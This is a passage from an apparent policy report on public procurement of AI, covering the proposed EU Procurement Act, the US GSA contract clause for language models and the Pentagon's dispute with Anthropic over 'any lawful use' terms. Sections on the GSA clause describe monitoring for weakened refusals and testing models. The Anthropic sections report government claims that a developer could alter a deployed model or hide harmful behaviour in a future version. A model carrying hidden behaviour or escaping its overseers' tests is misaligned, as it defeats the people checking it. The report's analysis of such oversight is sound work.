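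The proposed Act would apply directly in every member state (Jones Day, *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, 2026), so cities in Portugal and Finland would work from the same text. That should make contract terms easier to share. The Act would also cut the number of procedures from five to three and let buyers negotiate with bidders (European Commission, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*).

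Negotiation could help a city write better annexes, because the city could learn what suppliers can measure before it fixes its requirements. It would also give an experienced supplier more chances to talk the city into weak requirements, which is the problem Sanchez-Graells describes.

The Act's usual 30% minimum for quality may do less for safety than it seems to, because buyers could choose the criteria. Environmental aims, security and a preference for European suppliers would all count as quality, so a city could reach 30% without giving any points for safety tests.

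### A preference for European suppliers

Commission President von der Leyen promised to let public buyers prefer European products in certain strategic sectors, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'* (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026) reports that the proposed Act would set common rules for preferences that laws for particular sectors require. The Act contains no general rule to buy European, but in specified cases buyers could favour EU suppliers or exclude bids from countries that haven't promised European companies access to their own markets. The Commission could also restrict a country's access to EU procurement if the country broke its promises or if the restriction would protect the EU's economic security.

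The effect on AI would depend on those sector laws and on trade relations, above all with the United States. Where a preference applied, it could make up for a lower safety score. Suppose two bidders offer the same price, and the city gives up to 20 points for safety tests and 10 for being European. A European bidder with half marks for safety would get 20 points, the same as a foreign bidder with full marks.

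A preference for European suppliers would probably give buyers more influence over the suppliers that remain. A small European AI company needs a city's contract much more than OpenAI does, so it has more reason to accept an audit. Buying from European suppliers would also protect claimants if a trade dispute cut off foreign software.

But Europe would lose influence over the frontier developers, most of which are American or Chinese. The threat of exclusion changes a company's behaviour only if behaving better would let it back in. An American developer excluded for not being European can't easily fix that, however many test results it publishes. It might still reach the city through a European reseller, if the sector law counts the reseller's product as European. The city would then have a local supplier but no more access to the developer than before.

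The EU could still cooperate with buyers elsewhere, because governments can ask for the same tests without buying from the same companies. But a developer will prepare those tests only for governments it expects to sell to. If Europe and the United States both favoured their own suppliers, each developer would pay attention mainly to its home government's terms. The rule on market access could have the opposite effect, since it gives other countries a reason to open their markets to European companies. Negotiations over access would also be a good opportunity to agree on common safety terms for the AI that both sides buy.

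## The United States government's contract clause for language models

From 19 October 2026, contracting officers at the US General Services Administration (GSA) must include clause 552.239-7001 of the agency's acquisition regulation (GSAR) in new contracts for language models. The European model clauses, by contrast, are optional. Most of the GSA clause protects government data, but it also requires suppliers to report changes that weaken a model's safeguards and lets agencies run their own tests.

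### From managing risk to political neutrality

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to buy AI. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), a memorandum from the Biden administration, focused on systems that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that decides benefit claims. An earlier memorandum already required agencies to manage the risks of these systems. But an agency can't test a system if its contract gives it no access, so OMB told agencies in *M-24-18* to address matters such as access when they bought the system.

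The Trump administration replaced this memorandum with OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The new memorandum still called for agencies to track performance and manage risk, but it emphasized making it easy for vendors to offer their best products more than the old one had. It also directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, and GSA drafted its clause on that basis, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

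The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". In GSA's later wording, the first requires a model to be truthful and to indicate uncertainty, and the second requires it to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas". GSA gives diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of such a dogma.

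Safety researchers would probably welcome the first principle. The second is much harder to put in a contract. An agency can count how often a model gives the wrong date for a battle, but there is no agreed way to measure whether its answer about affirmative action is neutral.

### The March draft

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026. It planned to add the clause within weeks to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that GSA was using the comment process for catalogue updates, which is much shorter than formal rulemaking. GSA later extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

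GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came just after the government's public break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted. That dispute concerned the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the company's models, and two of the draft's terms were similar to that demand. One gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although suppliers would not have to retrain a model to comply.

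Suppose an official asks a model to profile everyone who attended a protest, which the law permits but the supplier's policy doesn't. Under the draft, the supplier could not have relied on its policy to block the request, and would probably have had to switch off any filter that enforced the policy. If the model still refused because of its training, the supplier would not have had to change the model.

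The same draft required suppliers to report changes that weakened a model's guardrails to GSA, but it also forbade them to apply some of the safeguards they had chosen. These terms are consistent only if the government decides which safeguards matter.

The draft also banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-American company had developed or controlled. A European developer would have lost access to these contracts no matter how safe its model was, much as an American developer might under a European preference.

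Suppliers objected strongly. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, warned that needless burdens could drive firms out of the federal market and leave the government less secure. The warning is plausible for AI developers that earn little from federal contracts, though the association could be expected to object because its members would bear the costs. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found serious deficiencies and argued that careful redrafting could fix some of them, while others came from deeper confusion about the technology.

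### Two rounds of changes

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and held a listening session in July. The draft covered only language models that process government data, but the law firm PilieroMazza said it made the duties of companies still in scope far more detailed and enforceable. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), those duties extended through the whole supply chain, even to companies that might have no part in the main contract.

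GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline and released the final text at the end of September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys and that process its data |
| Political neutrality | Efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
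| Who else is affected | Any company that provides the AI | Companies in certain roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| How long an agency can suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | No stated limit |
| Decommissioning costs the supplier may owe | All reasonable costs | Capped | At most 25% of the order |

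The final clause seems to omit both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. GSA pulled back from the licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Neither term appears in the two fullest accounts of the final clause, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and a FedScoop article by Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Wiley is a law firm that advises AI suppliers, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a ban on refusals.

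The final clause still overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it. But a supplier's rule against mass surveillance, for example, conflicts with the clause only if the clause permits mass surveillance. Without the March licence, the rule probably applies unless an agency negotiates a term that overrides it.

### Who should answer for a model

The main argument that summer was over who should be responsible for a model's compliance. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider to standards for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to issue it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia had the opposite worry, that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data.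 The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make a developer disclose the steps behind an answer.

Each objection is reasonable, but if GSA had accepted all of them in full, nobody would have been responsible for the model. In the final clause, the main contractor remains responsible and must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors. Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia asked for.

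Civil-society groups had mainly opposed the "unbiased AI principles". Four of them, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), signed a joint letter about the principles. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually.

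The clause no longer lists the principles, but the executive order still applies, and a supplier must document on request how it tests against them. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Anex-Ries thought that even the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity left officials some room to put political pressure on a supplier.

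That concern applies to government purchasing power in general. A president who can make truthfulness a condition of sale by executive order can also require that a model express a political opinion. A safety condition that names a test and a passing score is harder to misuse than one that leaves the judgement to an official.

### Which contracts it covers

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the rules for these deviations, which bind GSA's own contracting staff. New solicitations must use the new text from its effective date. For existing contracts, each contracting officer decides whether to add it and, if so, must give the supplier something in return. A chatbot contract from 2025 may therefore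 run to its end without the clause.

A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule, so a future administrator could remove the clause with a memo. GSA says formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. For now, a department that signs its own contract with an AI developer, as the Pentagon does, doesn't have to use the clause.

The clause applies to chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It also covers office software with a built-in AI assistant if government data goes into or comes out of the model. It normally does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, or to AI systems without a language model, such as a program that only classifies brain scans.

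### Government data

The March draft barred suppliers from using government data to train models for anyone else or to guide their own marketing and business strategy. The final clause lets cloud hosts, technical support staff and similar providers see government data only as needed for the contract.

The clause also protects what a supplier could learn by watching how the government uses a model. Suppose a competition authority's lawyers suddenly ask hundreds of questions about two airlines. Even if no single question is secret, together they suggest that the authority is investigating a merger. The final clause calls such information "government usage context", and its definition closely follows a test that Tillipman proposed at the listening session.

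At the end of the contract, the supplier must delete the data and anything it custom-built for the government, and document the deletion. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the deletion covers model weights the supplier fine-tuned for the agency, as well as copies and caches.

These rules could also keep an agency's safety tests useful for longer. If the test questions count as government data, as they did in the March draft, the developer is not allowed to train its next model on them.

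### When a model's refusals weaken

Suppose a software company sells an agency an assistant built on a frontier developer's model. On 1 March 2027 the developer updates the model. On 10 March the software company tests the new version and finds that it helps write a convincing phishing email in 20 out of 100 attempts, up from 2.

The software company now has seven calendar days to tell the agency. It must report any material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the model less truthful or less capable. According to Zava, the company must explain in the notice what changed and why, how it evaluated the change, and what harm it found. If the agency hears on 17 March, its staff will already have used the weaker model for 16 days.

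The seven days run from when the company identifies the change, not from the update, so a company that never tests its model has nothing to report. The clause would be much stronger if it required suppliers to run a fixed set of tests after every update. The word "material" also leaves room for argument, because the supplier is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to report. A rise from 2 failures to 20 is surely large enough, but a rise from 2 to 5 might not be.

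Under a second deadline, the contractor has to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause itself. (In the March draft, the 72-hour deadline was for security incidents.) A weaker model isn't in itself a violation, since the published accounts describe no minimum level of refusals, but failing to report it could be. If the software company kept quiet until April, it would probably have to report that failure too, which a company that had hidden the problem on purpose is unlikely to do. The 72-hour rule is more useful for honest mistakes, such as a subcontractor's engineer copying government prompts into the wrong database.

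When the supplier replaces a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. If the 1 March update replaced the old version overnight, the agency would have lost this chance to compare them.

The contractor may not control the timing, however, because another company may withdraw the underlying model. The contractor then has five business days to tell the agency, and must make its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. A contractor that used its full five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days to test the replacement, which is plenty of time for an agency that already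 has a set of tests.

### What the agency can do about it

After the notice, the agency may check the problem by running its own automated tests on the assistant as its staff use it. The supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools for this. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. They matter because the software company's filters and settings may make the assistant safer or less safe than the developer's model alone.

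The agency needs a fairly large set of tests. Suppose an update raises the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests from 2% to 6%. With 50 test requests, the agency would expect one failure before the update and three afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 requests it would expect 10 and 30, a difference of about three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Writing 500 good test requests is a lot of work for one agency, but GSA could write them once and share them with all its customers.

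These tests cover only what the government has bought, not the version the developer sells to banks or a more capable model it hasn't released.

The agency may also suspend its use of the assistant at any time without proving that anything is wrong, so it can act on the day the notice arrives. But suspension is easy only if the staff can manage without the assistant or have another available. The March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, which would make switching easier.

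As a last resort, the agency can terminate the contract for cause if the supplier has broken its terms. In June GSA added a requirement that the agency first give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem. After termination, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order like those of 2025.

None of these powers lets the agency make the developer restore the old safeguards. Losing one agency's business costs a frontier developer very little, but the developer might respond if many agencies suspended the same model in the same week. To do that, the agencies would need to know about one another's problems.

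### A warning that stays inside the government

Under the clause, only the government receives the warning about weaker safeguards. The March draft also barred the government from disclosing a supplier's confidential documentation unless a law required it, and in June GSA exempted trade secrets from the documents that suppliers must provide. Outside researchers and a hospital using the same model under a commercial contract wouldn't hear about the phishing problem. The European clauses, by contrast, include an option that lets a buyer publish the documentation.

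Secrecy has some advantages. A public notice that a model now helps with phishing would tell criminals which model to use. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel can also give rivals less reason to speed up. But neither advantage justifies keeping the warning secret after the developer has fixed the problem. Software companies commonly disclose security flaws once a repair is available, and GSA could do the same with these notices.

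Sharing the notices among agencies would be even simpler. Many agencies use the same few models, so the first to receive a warning could alert the rest. The published accounts of the clause describe no central register of notices. GSA could probably set one up without changing the clause, because the information is already part of the government's contract files.

Under the clause, agencies learn more about what a system did for them than about how its developer made it. The supplier of an AI agent must provide a summary of the agent's recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An official could use it to find out that an agent had opened the wrong file, but should not rely on it to learn why.

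### Developers that never see the data

Under the final clause, the contractor must pass its duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, if they handle government data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers clearly handles such data. This requirement, called a flow-down, is a good way to reach the company that trained the model, which the European template largely fails to do.

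But a cloud company may run the model on its own servers, so that the developer never sees the agency's data. The developer then knows most about how an update changed the model but may have no duty to tell anyone. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than on "the model's authorship". This makes sense for privacy rules, because a company can't leak data it doesn't have, but less sense for rules about weakened safeguards, because the developer makes the updates that could weaken them. GSA could solve this by keeping the data duties and extending the seven-day notice to any developer that supplies updates.

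The gap is smaller for a model that the contractor has downloaded, because the model doesn't change until the contractor replaces it. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July defending such open-weight models. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open ones keep customers from depending on a single provider.

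The final clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers publish only the numbers learned in training, from fully open models, whose developers also publish the code and training data. The main contractor must pass on the requirements about foreign origin and control for open-weight models, but not for fully open models or open-source components.

GSA had asked commenters in June whether the clause dealt with the risk that a foreign owner could secretly change a model, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The distinction is reasonable given that risk, because outsiders can look for signs of tampering in published training data but have no reliable way to find a hidden behaviour from the weights alone. Few developers publish all their training data, so the exception will probably apply to only a small number of models.

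### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Neither the White House Accord on Super Intelligence nor the main AI bills in Congress appear to tie safety commitments to federal contracts. Reuters reported in early December that the six companies that signed the voluntary accord have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The reported terms don't make federal sales depend on these commitments, so a company could presumably abandon its audits and keep selling to agencies.

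The three main proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to a December 2026 comparison by the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. These regulatory powers would apply whether or not a developer sells to the government.

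GSA could connect the accord to purchasing without waiting for Congress. Through its formal rulemaking, it could require any developer that has signed the accord to give agencies its auditor's report and to tell them within seven days if the audits stop. The companies have already promised to hire the auditors, so the extra cost would be small. If the audits cover unreleased models, agencies would learn something about how the developer manages them, which they can't learn by testing a finished chatbot.

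## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which GSA's clause doesn't bind, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. An appeals court in Washington later upheld a separate exclusion under a different law.

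### Two limits that existed only on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

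Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. If an officer had broken the policy, the company would probably have heard about it only from a partner or a journalist.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have regarded the limits as a security problem at this stage. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

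### The January memo and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, describes the memo in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) and reads the second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, a model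 trained to refuse a lawful request could be as unacceptable as a contract that forbids it.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account that the government doesn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

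Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The paperwork followed on 2 and 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

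### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI's agreement accepts any lawful use and refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman explains that the main difference from Anthropic's position is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. OpenAI's limits depend on rules that the government interprets, although OpenAI says the contract ties them to the law as it stands today.

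Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March Altman had announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

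The word "intentionally" is open to broad interpretation. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the result includes profiles of 400 Americans. The government could say it intended to investigate only the dealer. Tillipman argues that the exception could negate the rule unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or controls such incidental results.

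OpenAI may still be better able to enforce its terms. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls monitoring, and that it can update the classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests). It could therefore notice and block misuse that Anthropic would never have seen. But the January memo suggests that the Pentagon objects to such blocks too. OpenAI had published only parts of the agreement when Tillipman wrote, so outsiders could not tell what happens if its safeguards stop a lawful request.

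### Why a supplier's remedies come late

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal the Pentagon can use to develop prototypes outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can end the work at its convenience and order changes to it. In return, the supplier gets a formal process for disputes under the Contract Disputes Act. That act doesn't cover other transactions, so the supplier has only the rights it negotiated.

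Even the ordinary process would do little to enforce a safety limit. Suppose a contract forbids domestic surveillance, and the developer discovers that an agency has run its model on two million Americans' messages. The developer can file a claim, but it typically has to keep supplying the model during the dispute. If it wins two years later, it will usually get money, but the agency will have read the messages long before then.

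The developer could instead end the agreement, if the terms allow, but this would also stop every harmless use of the model. The government may also not accept the termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A limit in Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon might not apply when the military uses Claude through another company. Claude runs on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the terms governing that use may be in a commercial contract between Palantir and Anthropic.

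### How far the exclusion reached

When the government ends a contract, the supplier loses one customer. If the government designates the supplier a supply-chain risk, other contractors also can't use its product in work the designation covers. The government went further than this with Anthropic.

| Measure | Whom it cut Anthropic off from | Legal position after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending its agreement | The Pentagon as a direct customer | The Pentagon's right to do this is undisputed |
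| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin ruled against most of the agencies |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the military | The government concedes that no statute supports it |
| Designation under section 3252, a law on defence systems | National security systems, including as a subcontractor | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Pentagon's supply chain, including its contractors' defence work | The appeals court upheld it |

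Under Hegseth's ban, a company that makes army boots would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department or give up its military customers.

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. For a developer with OpenAI's revenue, it would be worth accepting safety conditions that cost up to 4% of sales to avoid a $2 billion loss, compared with 0.4% to keep a contract worth that ceiling. A government that buys too little AI to influence a developer as a customer can therefore still influence it by threatening the developer's sales to others.

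### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), where a supplier has 60 days to file (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other measures before Lin in California, who suspended them on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

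Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before the measures took effect.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one for Anthropic came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon also asserted that no less intrusive measure would work but did not discuss any.

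The government's technical case had also changed. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government didn't contest this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

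Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government.

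The 2018 law is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read these words in their everyday sense. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do when it trains each version, so in his view it can manipulate the product. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic can't reach models that are already deployed, but he didn't consider this decisive because the Pentagon would need newer versions.

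The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

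The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, while Katsas thought the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Their readings of the statutes don't conflict, since the laws differ and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one.

The evidence partly supports each of them. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and said that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term, which supports Katsas's view. But the dispute was already in the news by then, and Michael complained about the press in his memo, which is hard to explain if the press didn't matter. The friendly email of 4 March also suggests that the Pentagon didn't expect sabotage. Anthropic probably wouldn't have been punished if it had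 accepted the term, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts also makes further review more likely.

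### The government's case

A military that builds a supplier's model into its planning needs to know that the model will keep working. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin noted that this was an offer to make the limits more flexible. But an officer facing a missile attack would see the need for the company's permission as a veto.

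The limits could also grow. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said that it had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably wonder whether it would object to a future one.

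The second part of the case is about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither controls Anthropic's usage policy. If companies could decide which lawful operations to support, the most capable developer would gain a say in defence policy that nobody had voted to give it. This argument would apply equally to a company that wanted fewer restraints on the military than the law imposes.

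Both arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from, but they are weaker reasons for a designation. The majority answered that Claude was also built into contractors' products, and that checking each use would have been slow and uncertain. This explains why the Pentagon might want contractors to remove Claude from defence systems, but it doesn't explain a ban on selling to the boot maker's accounts department, and the government no longer defends that ban.

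### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. For the limit on lethal autonomous warfare, it said Claude wasn't reliable enough for a use where a mistake could kill the wrong people. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen how its model fails in tests. Manufacturers of other equipment also tell customers when a use is unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon he wasn't second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

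Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance mainly by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, a government might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about where people have been and what they have bought. No team of analysts could read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of every resident. "Any lawful use" is a weak protection if lawmakers assumed that nobody could do this.

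The argument about reliability fits a contract better than the one about surveillance. The two sides could have agreed that Anthropic would lift the limit once Claude passed a test, although nobody yet has a convincing test for such a task. Anthropic has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its position is easier to defend as a refusal to take part, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

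### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract", in which rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from private deals between the government and individual developers. Such a deal binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without public debate. The government decides what is lawful and acts on that decision, and the developer can object only afterwards. Tillipman thinks this problem is deeper than whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI. She concludes that Congress and the courts should settle the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

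As Tillipman acknowledges, the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whether or not a contract mentions them. But Anthropic was worried about uses that current law permits.

OpenAI responds that technical controls can stop misuse as it happens. Tillipman agrees that they may be the most meaningful protection available. But they last only as long as the government tolerates them. Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

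Tillipman's point about late remedies seems to hold despite the quick responses that followed her March article. Lin suspended most of the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her ruling protects a supplier from punishment and doesn't oblige the Pentagon to respect any limit on how it uses AI. Public pressure led OpenAI to amend its agreement within three days, but it can hardly work for a classified use that nobody outside the government knows about.

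The best reply to Tillipman's argument is that Congress has been slow, while a contract term is available now. None of the three main federal AI bills has become law. If a developer waits for legislation, the military may already have built the application the developer feared by the time a law passes. Until then, a weak contractual limit can be better than none, which the argument doesn't rule out.

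Her criticism is most convincing where a contract is supposed to restrain the government itself, because the government is then the customer, the first interpreter of the terms and the party whose conduct is in question. It is less convincing for terms that bind the supplier. If a developer fails to deliver promised test results, the agency can see the breach immediately and withhold payment. So procurement is better suited to making developers more transparent than to making governments use AI with restraint.

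### Effects on other developers

OpenAI's agreement is the clearest evidence that the Pentagon's pressure changed another developer's terms, though it isn't conclusive. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" formula on the same day that the government punished Anthropic for refusing it. But negotiations had been under way for several days, and OpenAI might have accepted the formula anyway. Hegseth had also told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, which, if true, suggests that their terms contained few limits for the Pentagon to remove.

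GSA's March draft had briefly extended similar terms to civilian agencies. Trade associations told Lin that companies in the defence industry had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some would have to redesign products to keep their Pentagon work. These associations sided with Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the disruption, but the government didn't dispute that contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude.

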